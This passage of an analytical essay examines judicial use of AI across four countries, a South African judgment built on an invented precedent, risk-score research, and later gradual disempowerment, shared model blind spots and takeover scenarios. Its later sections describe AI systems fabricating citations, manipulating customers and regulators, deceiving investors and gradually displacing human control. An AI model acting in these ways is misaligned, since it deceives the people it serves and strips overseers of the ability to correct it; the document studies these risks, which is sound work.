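The evidence may also come from AI. England's Civil Justice Council wants witnesses and experts to declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). If a judge asks AI to summarize an AI-written statement, the witness's account has been through AI twice before the judge reads it.

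### The rules in four countries

England and Wales, India, China and Brazil all reserve the final decision for a human judge. They differ in how binding their rules are and in what they do to make AI use visible.

| | Form of the rules | Main limits | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Guidance (2025) and a position statement (2026) | AI may not decide cases or displace a judge's reasoning | Judges may use only approved tools |
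| India | Draft regulations (2026) | No outcome by algorithm alone, and no risk scores | Lawyers must tell the court when they use AI |
| China | Supreme People's Court opinion (2022) | AI may not decide in place of a judge | Courts may also use AI to supervise judges |
| Brazil | Binding resolution (2025) | No AI without human review, and no scores for reoffending | Court systems must log AI help with drafting |

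The English judiciary calls its approach "cautious but positive" in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not displace the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, and that a steering group must assess new tools before judges use them. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges have had a secure version of Microsoft Copilot since at least November 2025, when the justice minister Sarah Sackman mentioned it in a written answer, *Courts* (2025).

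India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on the use of AI in courts in June 2026, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft in late November. They would forbid using AI to reach a judgment, pass sentence or decide whether a witness is credible, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). They would also prohibit scores for the risk of reoffending or failing to appear in court, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*. But they would allow software to prioritize cases. If software sets the order in which a judge hears bail applications, it affects how long applicants stay in jail.

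China's Supreme People's Court declared in December 2022 that AI must never decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and that judges may decline its help. But earlier that year, the South China Morning Post had reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. If courts still work this way, judges have to do extra work whenever they disagree with the system.

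Under Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, a judge may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to write it. The court's internal system must record the use either way, for statistics and possible audits. An auditor could use these records to find judges who sign AI drafts almost unchanged, but the losing party does not automatically see the records.

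None of these prohibitions specifies how much of the thinking a judge must do. A judge who signs an AI draft after two minutes has still formally decided the case, so a ban on outcomes "by algorithm alone" might apply to almost no cases. England's ban on displacing judicial reasoning is stricter, but people outside the judge's office have little way to check whether judges comply.

### What a judge notices

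Judges can obey all these rules and still know a case mainly through a summary. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, of the University of Amsterdam, argue that this could impair judicial perception, the ability to notice the important facts of a case and give them due weight. Most rules on AI try to protect discretion, the judge's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. But discretion depends on perception, because judges cannot consider facts they have not noticed.

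Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant, and the file runs to 400 pages. An AI summary reports that the tenant missed four payments and ignored two warnings, but it omits a hospital letter on page 212 showing that the tenant was in intensive care at the time. The judge has the power to delay the eviction but sees no reason to use it. Because every sentence in the summary is true, the judge has no warning that something is missing. A military commander has the same problem when software has discarded an option.

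Van Domselaar and Banks argue from three hypothetical cases, each with a different AI tool. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), they consider how the tools might improve a judge's perception, but conclude that the tools are more likely to draw attention away from the particulars of a case or entrench the judge's existing bias. They expect that judges could gradually become worse at noticing such particulars. These are predictions, and hypothetical cases cannot show how often the harm would occur.

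A fair test would compare AI summaries with the way judges work now. Judges already rely on clerks' notes and on lawyers who select the facts that suit their clients, and a tired judge may never reach an important document late in a long file. An AI tool that found the document would leave the judge better informed. Researchers could plant an important fact deep in a long file, give the file to judges with or without an AI summary, and count how many in each group mention the fact in their decisions.

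Courts could also show the summary to both sides before the judge relies on it. The tenant's lawyer has a stronger incentive to point out the missing letter than a judge working alone with the software. This would take little of the judge's time, but it would help less when the tenant has no lawyer.

### FJL v TGO

In a South African case from 2026, the judgment relied in five places on *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that does not exist. A wealthy divorced father wanted to move his two children from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ruled against him, and in March 2026 ordered that the children stay at the school while he tried to appeal.

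The father's lawyers found this and other errors. Three judges heard his appeal in *FJL v TGO* (High Court of South Africa, 2026), and one of them, Judge Opperman, listed twelve errors in a separate opinion. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. The mother's barrister had not supplied any of the false references, though some were attributed to her in the acting judge's text.

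The appeal court made no finding on whether the acting judge had delegated the decision to AI. Opperman called AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not decide the point because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. The other two judges declined to discuss AI. Opperman added that if the "true decision maker was a machine", this would have infringed the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. That remark does not bind later courts, as the law firm Webber Wentzel notes in *The right to a human judge*.

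All three judges upheld the order, although the acting judge's reasons for it were indefensible. Opperman reconsidered the question using real cases and concluded that the father had deliberately caused the crisis by no longer paying the school fees.

India's Supreme Court set a much stricter rule the same month. It held that a higher court must set aside any decision containing even "an iota" of invented material, whether or not the material affected the result. This rule gives judges a strong incentive to check their sources. But in the South African case, it would have put the children's schooling back in doubt because of a mistake that neither parent made. Opperman's method avoids that, provided the appeal court has time to decide the case again.

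Both methods depend on somebody finding the error. In *South Africa* (2026), Broughton reports that a labour arbitrator relied on a non-existent judgment when he let six former Post Office employees pursue their unfair dismissal claims. The people running the insolvent Post Office challenged his ruling in court and won. In both South African cases, the side that objected could pay for lawyers. A dismissed worker without a lawyer might never have looked up the citation.

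### Reasons written by AI

Opperman explains that invented cases are so damaging because other people must be able to find the law and check it. A judge who gives reasons commits to particular grounds, which the losing side can then attack. The reasons also allow an appeal court to correct a specific mistake without guessing what went wrong. People who were not involved can use them to find out what the law is. A landlord, for example, can learn from someone else's case and avoid a lawsuit.

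Judicial reasons written by AI can serve much of their purpose even if they do not record how the decision was reached. A judge's written reasons are also an imperfect record, since the judge may decide on instinct and find the arguments later. An appeal court can still check whether the cited cases exist and support the result, whoever wrote the reasons.

Judges who use AI to draft opinions may lose the discipline of writing. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot construct a convincing argument for the result they had in mind, and so they change the result. A language model can write a fluent justification for either side, so a judge who asks for one may never run into this difficulty. A judge could restore some of it by having the model argue for both sides, or by writing down the main grounds before asking for a draft.

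In a 1999 South African arbitration, Dario Milo, then a trainee lawyer, wrote the first draft of the arbitrator's award. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to Milo. Milo (2026) recalls in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that the appeal court disagreed, because the parties had agreed to his help and he had worked under the arbitrator's direction. It also mattered that the arbitrator had formed his views before Milo began writing. A model that drafts a judgment before the judge has formed a view is much less comparable to a human assistant.

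Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, goes further, arguing that a court's authority to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend (article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026). He says statistical systems cannot supply these because they find correlations and do not give reasons specific to the case. That describes risk scores well, but language models do produce text about the particular case, so the stronger part of his argument is that someone must be able to defend that text.

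Appeals may also miss a pattern of bias if the stated reasons for decisions differ from the real causes. Suppose a model tends to award less to people who write poor English, but always gives a respectable reason, such as vague evidence. An appeal court might correct a few awards without discovering the cause. UNSW's *AI Insider* warns that each decision can be plausible while the decisions as a group are skewed. Courts would need to compare many cases to find such a pattern, as they would to find the biases of human judges.

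Delegation will be harder to detect as AI improves. The acting judge's delegation was discovered because the draft cited an invented case, but a draft with accurate citations would have looked like any other judgment. Webber Wentzel points out that South African judges' deliberations are confidential, so a litigant who suspects a machine decided the case can rarely prove it.

Rules on disclosure could help, but countries disagree about them. Webber Wentzel reports that English judges generally need not describe their preparatory work and that New Zealand tells judges they need not disclose the use of a chatbot. Under Council of Europe guidelines, by contrast, parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and explain what it contributed. Judges may fear that every losing party will use such a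 statement to attack the decision, and those who relied on AI most have the strongest motive to omit it. Brazil's automatic record doesn't depend on judges' honesty, at least while they use the court's own software.

### How judges respond to a score

Two decades of American experience with risk scores show that judges do not simply follow the software they are given. These scores estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court upheld a six-year sentence for Eric Loomis, although the company that produced his score treated its formula as a trade secret. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine the sentence.

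From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that this increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac then studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges there responded to the scores, but were often more lenient with young defendants than the scores suggested. Young people received high risk scores because of their age, while judges may have seen youth as a reason for mercy. Overall, neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably.

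Judges can introduce a bias of their own when they override a score. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants.

The best experiment was in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed about 1,900 cases. The court gave the judge a risk score in roughly half of them, chosen at random. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. The researchers also estimated that decisions based on the score alone, or on a language model alone, would have been worse than the judge's. The experiment covered only one county and a simple scoring system, and the language model is no longer current.

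These studies suggest that judges are more likely to ignore a score than to defer to it, so automation bias was not the main problem. Draft judgments may affect judges differently. A score is only a number, so the judge still has to write an argument for the decision. A draft already includes the argument, so accepting it takes less work than rejecting it.

Other experiments have tested AI in the judge's place. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. In a 2026 follow-up based on a dispute over a car accident, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while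 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

This is impressive evidence of consistency, but only on invented cases with a known legal answer and a short, orderly file. Real judges must also decide what happened. And it isn't obvious that a court should ignore sympathy, since the law often allows judges to consider it, especially in sentencing.

### The case for automating more

Delay is the best reason to let AI decide ordinary cases. Legal Futures' *High Court judge reprimanded for judgment delays* (2026) reports that an English judge took up to 13 months to deliver judgments. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* reports more than 93,000 matters pending before India's Supreme Court, and Indian courts as a whole have tens of millions. Brazil had about 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024, or more than 4,000 for each judge. A worker who waits five years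 for a judgment on unpaid wages may lose their home before it arrives, however good the judgment is. Sackman has said that courts cannot remain "stuck in the analogue age" while big law firms use advanced AI (Rose, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, 2026).

Human judges are also inconsistent. In a 2007 study of American asylum cases, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used simulations based on more than 750,000 arrests in New York City to estimate that an algorithm could have reduced crime by people awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The results from Kentucky and Virginia suggest that these gains would shrink if judges could override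 the algorithm, which is an argument for taking the decision away from judges.

Courts could begin by automating cases where both sides agree to it. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who until recently led the civil courts of England and Wales, has asked whether people should be able to choose between a machine and a human judge (adjudicatethisandthat, in *An Adjudicator's Toolkit*). Two companies that disagree over an invoice could reasonably choose a machine's decision today over a hearing next year. The choice is less free for someone in jail who could have a machine decide their case tomorrow or wait six months for a judge.

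Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, would let AI summarize documents but never decide cases (Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Supporters of automation can reply that the losing party could still appeal to a human judge. Whether the right to appeal answers his objection depends on what happens to the human judges.

### Would appeals still work?

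Suppose a country has 100,000 ordinary cases a year and 200 judges, who each decide 500. They get 6% of cases wrong, while an AI system would get 4% wrong. The country lets the AI decide every case and keeps only enough judges to hear appeals. Half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, and the judges correct 70% of the wrong decisions that are appealed.

| | Human judges decide first | AI decides first |
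|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong decisions that reach appeal | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 2,100 | 1,400 |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 3,900 | 2,600 |

In this invented example, automation leaves 1,300 fewer people with a wrong decision, and everyone gets an answer sooner. If 5,000 people appeal and each appeal takes as long as an ordinary case, ten judges can hear them all. An opponent of automation has to explain why a country should employ the other 190 judges.

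One reason to keep many human judges is that the AI deciding cases may get worse. Suppose a faulty update causes it to misread a common type of contract, and 30,000 people appeal in one year. Ten judges would need six years to hear the appeals. With 200 judges, the country could assign 60 to the appeals and finish within a year, though other cases would have to wait.

A slower problem is training the next ten judges. Appeal judges usually learn to assess evidence by hearing ordinary cases or arguing them as lawyers. After 25 years of automation, the original ten will have retired, and their successors may never have questioned a witness. They will also have seen only contested cases, so they won't know what a normal case looks like. If they correct 40% of the wrong decisions appealed to them instead of 70%, 3,200 wrong decisions will stand, and nearly half of the benefit over the human system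 will be lost before anyone measures it.

The country could keep ten more judges to decide a random 5% of ordinary cases from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer. They would disagree with the AI in up to 500 of those 5,000 cases, about 200 because the AI was wrong and 300 because the judges were. A panel would then have to work out who was right in each case. The sample would reveal a faulty update within weeks, including errors in cases that nobody appeals, and the work would train future appeal judges. Twenty judges would still need three years to clear 30,000 appeals, so a cautious country would keep more than twenty or automate one type of case at a time.

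South African judges have resolved to preserve their skills in research, reasoning and writing judgments while adopting AI, according to *FJL v TGO*. Such a resolution needs to specify how many cases judges will handle without AI, because otherwise a court under pressure from its backlog will probably give the work to the software.

### Law that only AI can follow

Over a longer period, AI could change the law itself as well as who applies it. Lawmakers have had to keep rules fairly simple, because officials, lawyers and judges must be able to use them. An AI system can apply a rule with hundreds of exceptions. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and one with twenty has more than a million. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write and amend its laws, which it expected to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

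More detailed law might be fairer. A fixed speed limit is the same on an empty road in sunshine as on a crowded one in fog. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in 2017 that governments would replace such rules with "microdirectives", exact instructions for each situation, such as a safe speed shown on the driver's dashboard. Drivers would find these instructions easier to obey than today's law. AI could also explain complicated rules to people who cannot afford a lawyer, as the family judge's summaries did for the parents.

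A driver may be able to obey an instruction without being able to challenge it. To argue that an instruction to drive at 43 kilometres an hour was unreasonable, the driver would need to know why the system chose that number and what it told other drivers. Voters would have the same trouble deciding whether the law needs changing. If people ask an AI system what the law means, and the court uses the same system to interpret it, everyone could take a mistake for settled law.

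A legislature could keep the law open to challenge, as the Dutch rule on students' travel expenses was, by requiring a short public version of each law that prevails over the software whenever the two conflict. It could also ask randomly chosen citizens to read the public version and predict the outcomes of some ordinary cases. If most of them do no better than chance, the law is too complicated, even if the software applies it well.

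## How losses in one institution weaken the others

Armies, laboratories, police forces and courts often correct one another. A judge can throw out evidence that the police obtained improperly, a scientist can show that a forensic method does not work, and a soldier can refuse an illegal order. Outsiders can also help an institution that has lost understanding. Journalists exposed the Dutch student grants algorithm, and NNSA made Fogbank again with help from industry. Outsiders will find it harder to help if AI has weakened them too.

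In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps that losses of this kind could spread through a whole society:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well, despite wars and pollution.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. A system that relies on AI instead has less reason to serve people.
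4. AI may win many of the key roles, in part because it can pursue its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would. This could move the system further from human interests.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, since rich companies, for example, can influence governments.
6. People could therefore gradually lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case might not survive.

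In this account, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI do well, so their competitors copy them. Officials later find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. This can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system deceiving people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even if they get richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. If a town's income doubles while AI-run companies grow a hundredfold, the townspeople are better off at first. But the companies can outbid them for land, electricity and politicians' attention, so a relative loss could eventually become an absolute one.

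The paper applies the argument to the economy, culture and the state. It also names research and law but does not fully develop the argument for them, so it covers laboratories and courts less completely than armies and police.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, fight wars, police the streets and staff offices. Citizens can do these things badly or stop doing them, so even a government that cares nothing for its people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did this work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would largely disappear, and citizens would have little leverage beyond their votes.

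Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states funded by oil revenue. An oil well needs few workers, so a ruler who controls the wells can pay for a government without asking most citizens for anything. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs but little say in how the country is run.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries, those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

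Norway's experience with oil suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they exist before it arrives. But oil revenue can replace only the taxes citizens pay. Norway still needs people to staff its police, courts and army, while a government with capable enough AI might not.

### Refusing an order

The people who carry out a government's orders can refuse them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit did not, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal has also protected people from faulty machines. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, although he could not be sure.

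Refusal often fails, however. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The Chinese leadership imprisoned him and sent other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Rulers can also hire people who are less likely to refuse. Bahrain has recruited many of its police from abroad, and foreign recruits helped suppress protests in Bahrain in 2011.

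AI would reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade. Suppose an illegal operation needs 200 officers, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is 98%. If the operation needs only five people to supervise machines, the chance falls to about 10%. Real officers influence one another, so fear may keep them all obedient, or one refusal may encourage many more. Either way, a ruler can find five loyal people much more easily than 200.

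Developers could train machines to refuse illegal orders, and an army of such machines might be harder to misuse than a human one. But copies of one model tend to act alike, so a ruler who controlled the training could change the whole army's behaviour with a single update.

### One case through four institutions

Several weak institutions could fail the same person, as in this invented case. After a night of riots, police use software to identify the voices on a recording of people planning arson. The software often confuses speakers who share a regional accent. It matches one of the voices to a bus driver who was at home that night, and an AI model drafts a police report describing the match as strong.

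The court is overloaded because the police can now bring three times as many cases. The judge reads an AI summary of the file, which repeats the claim that the match is strong but omits a technician's note that the recording was poor. The driver's lawyer asks a university laboratory to test the voice software. To save time, the scientists have an AI model label the speakers in their test recordings. The police software is built on the same model, so both confuse the same voices, and the software passes the test.

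The government then decides to punish everyone the software has named. Arresting them would once have taken hundreds of officers, and one of them might have known the driver or believed his alibi. Now software freezes the suspects' bank accounts and cancels their travel passes without any official meeting them.

Most parts of this story resemble real events, from arrests on uncorroborated face matches to Australia's robodebt scheme. But there is no known case in which the police, the court, the scientists and the people carrying out the order all failed together because of AI. Any one of them could have saved the driver. A judge might have listened to the recording, or the scientists might have used recordings of people they knew.

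### Shared models and shared mistakes

The checks are more likely to all fail together if they have the same weaknesses. Suppose the police, the court and the laboratory each check the same 1,000 errors, and each misses 200 of them.

| | Unrelated weaknesses | A shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that any one check misses | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that two checks both miss | 40 | 111 |
| Errors that all three miss | 8 | 101 |

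In the right-hand column, all three institutions share a model that cannot recognize 100 of the errors, and each misses another 100 for unrelated reasons. The third check then catches only 10 of the 111 errors that the first two missed, compared with 32 of 40 when all the weaknesses are unrelated. An inspector who tested each institution separately would not notice the difference, because each check still catches 80% of the errors.

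*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that essential institutions may fail at the same time if they depend on the same models, though it does not estimate how often. Buying models from different companies may help less than expected. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made very similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

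A government could look for shared blind spots by planting a known error in a mock case and following it from the police to the court. It could also make sure at least one check does not rely on AI at all.

### When a loss becomes permanent

Even a country that treated the bus driver this way might recover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish dependence on AI from the loss of the means of revision, the practical ways people can challenge decisions, change the systems' objectives and take back authority. People who delegate nearly everything may still have these means. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, which could happen even while they keep their formal authority.

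How much influence people have today is therefore a poor guide to whether they can keep it. A court whose judges still decide every case but have trained no successors may be closer to permanently losing human influence than a court that uses AI for most cases and keeps fifty practising judges.

Chin and colleagues similarly count being unable to change goals as one way to lose control. For example, a police force might keep lowering reported crime after people can no longer give it a better goal.

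Recovery also depends on how many experts remain, because experts train their replacements. If an office has 20 experts and each can train two more in five years, it will have 60 after five years and 180 after ten. It can keep using AI in the meantime. An office with no experts has to learn from old records, another country or AI. Records often leave out what people learned through practice, and other countries may have automated the same work. AI could be an excellent teacher, but the students would have no independent way to tell whether it was teaching them to find its mistakes.

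Some people may also want to prevent a recovery. A ruler who benefits from automated police has no reason to bring back officers who might refuse an order, and the public may no longer be able to make the ruler do so.

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control, even if no one notices it. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way back has closed. No known failure of automation in armies, laboratories, police forces or courts comes close to meeting that standard.

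### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for treating the public as onlookers. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it.

Some of that feedback could begin before AI has done much harm, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause enough withdrawals to make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organize against it before it does. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects people to divide over AI in their private lives. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent being told what to do and rebel.

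Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union has stricter laws on AI than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over both the technology and public debate. These differences could make the loss of control less permanent, since a country that automated its courts too far could get help from one that had not. But early choices can be hard to reverse. A British law of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and engineers still have to work with the result.

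Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists. Such a break could stop or redirect AI development. But Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval, that the authorities could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that people could still lose control permanently.

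The critique argues convincingly against a smooth decline, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. When English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops against them. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about its troops siding with the crowd. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution. If the critique and this assumption are both right, resistance has its best chance while governments still need people to suppress it.

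### Objections and replies

Healthy institutions might keep one another healthy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes, led to an online discussion with some of the paper's co-authors. The critic asked why systems that start out serving people would not help one another keep doing so. A co-author replied that the influence could easily go the other way. Both can happen. A working court can improve a police force as long as its judges understand the evidence. In November 2026, for example, a federal judge gave American detectives a strong reason to corroborate face matches.

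A more fundamental objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, could be better in every respect. A citizen who gets a fair, clearly explained decision in a minute may have more control over their life than one who waits a year for an official to decide.

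In *Also very rough response*, a co-author of the paper replied that the outcome depends on whom the AI serves. If it serves the American government as an institution, elected leaders may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. The critic answered that leaders would foresee the first danger and adjust the AI's goals, and that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. A clear purpose would help, but a police force has to both catch criminals and respect suspects' rights, and somebody has to decide what to do when the two conflict.

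The critic also argued that people would keep their property and their votes. If AI systems earned no wages, the income from their work would go to their human owners. Even if they did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of the money and give it to people. The co-author replied that the state enforces both property rights and taxes, so people would rely on it even more than they do now. Another participant added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

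Legal power can also outlast real power. Britain collects taxes in the name of the King, who has very little say in how the government spends them. Sahoo predicts something similar for voters, who would keep their votes while automated systems made the decisions that matter. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The comparison is good evidence that formal and real power can separate for centuries, but it does little to show that this can happen without anyone noticing.

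The critic accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence but doubts that the few dozen people in charge of leading states and AI companies would lose theirs, unless the AI was misaligned. The critic guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But if an army, a police force and the courts obey a few people and can never refuse them, the rest of the population has still lost control of those institutions.

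Gradual change might also give people time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have strong incentives to solve it and powerful AI to help. A co-author replied that some leaders would accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years even if AI took over afterwards. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might still fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

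The critic also tried to make the best case for the other side, in which companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, customers prefer flattery, and the warnings never come. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still doubted it, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. This argument depends on people still being able to check what AI tells them.

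### What researchers have measured

The largest study of disempowerment in real AI use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examines individuals rather than institutions. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of its authors work at Anthropic, and two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study treats people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

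Researchers can seldom tell someone's real values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, appeared in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret taking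 a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models only to please users might make the problem worse.

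Sharma and colleagues say little about institutions. For privacy reasons, they could examine only single conversations, so they could not follow a person or a court over time. They also do not count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A judge who received an accurate summary of a file would probably not count as disempowered, even if nobody at the court could still analyse a file unaided. They suggest, but did not test, one way individual losses could affect society: teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, while producing work that reflects human values less well.

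*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a mathematical index for one person who takes advice from AI:

Disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals with no adviser. E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to achieve those same goals at time t, after the advice has influenced what they do. If someone could have scored 70 alone but now expects to score 55, the index is 15. Helpful advice lowers the index. The index does not cover cases where the adviser changes what the person wants, which the paper calls "hands free and aim moved". Regular tests of how well an institution's staff work without AI would serve a similar purpose to the index.

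Research on armed forces is at an even earlier stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly to detect in time, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. It suggests that researchers might then study armed forces over several years for early signs of disempowerment.

Even without a formal definition, governments could record how many people must cooperate for the state to carry out a mass arrest, how many of the checks on a criminal conviction use the same model, and how long each institution would need to resume its work without AI. If the number of people needed for a mass arrest fell from 200 to five in the same year that the last independent laboratory adopted the police's model, each institution's own records would show only part of the danger.

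## Scenarios between today and a rapid takeoff

How long people have to notice these losses depends on how fast AI improves and how fast institutions adopt it. In the slowest scenarios, AI spreads as gradually as earlier technologies did. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 that owners had to redesign their factories before electricity made them much more productive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will also take decades to transform the economy.

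In the fastest scenario, a single AI system improves itself and surpasses everyone within days. Courts and armies may have delegated very little to AI by then, so the system has to seize power from a weak starting position. In the slower scenarios, people hand over much of the power themselves. These scenarios need a reason for people to continue for years after the first warnings, which is usually competition.

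Most of the scenarios also involve misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want. In outer misalignment, developers train the system towards the wrong goal, such as fewer reported crimes, and it learns that goal. In inner misalignment, training produces a system with a goal its developers did not choose.

### Christiano's three stories

In the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI takes over work in companies, police forces and governments, and each system pursues something easy to measure, such as profit. For a while people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. A regulator might find that a company is raising its profits by misleading customers, and ban the practice. As the systems grow more complex, correcting them becomes too hard for people, so AI takes over that job too, again guided by something easy to measure. Eventually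 companies make much of their money by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers falsely tell investors who try to do good with their wealth that it is working, and the investors have no way to find out the truth.

Human understanding fails in this story when people can no longer tell whether a new measure would be better than the old one. Many sense that something is wrong but can't say what to change. Experts reasonably disagree, because most people do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano doubts that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong.

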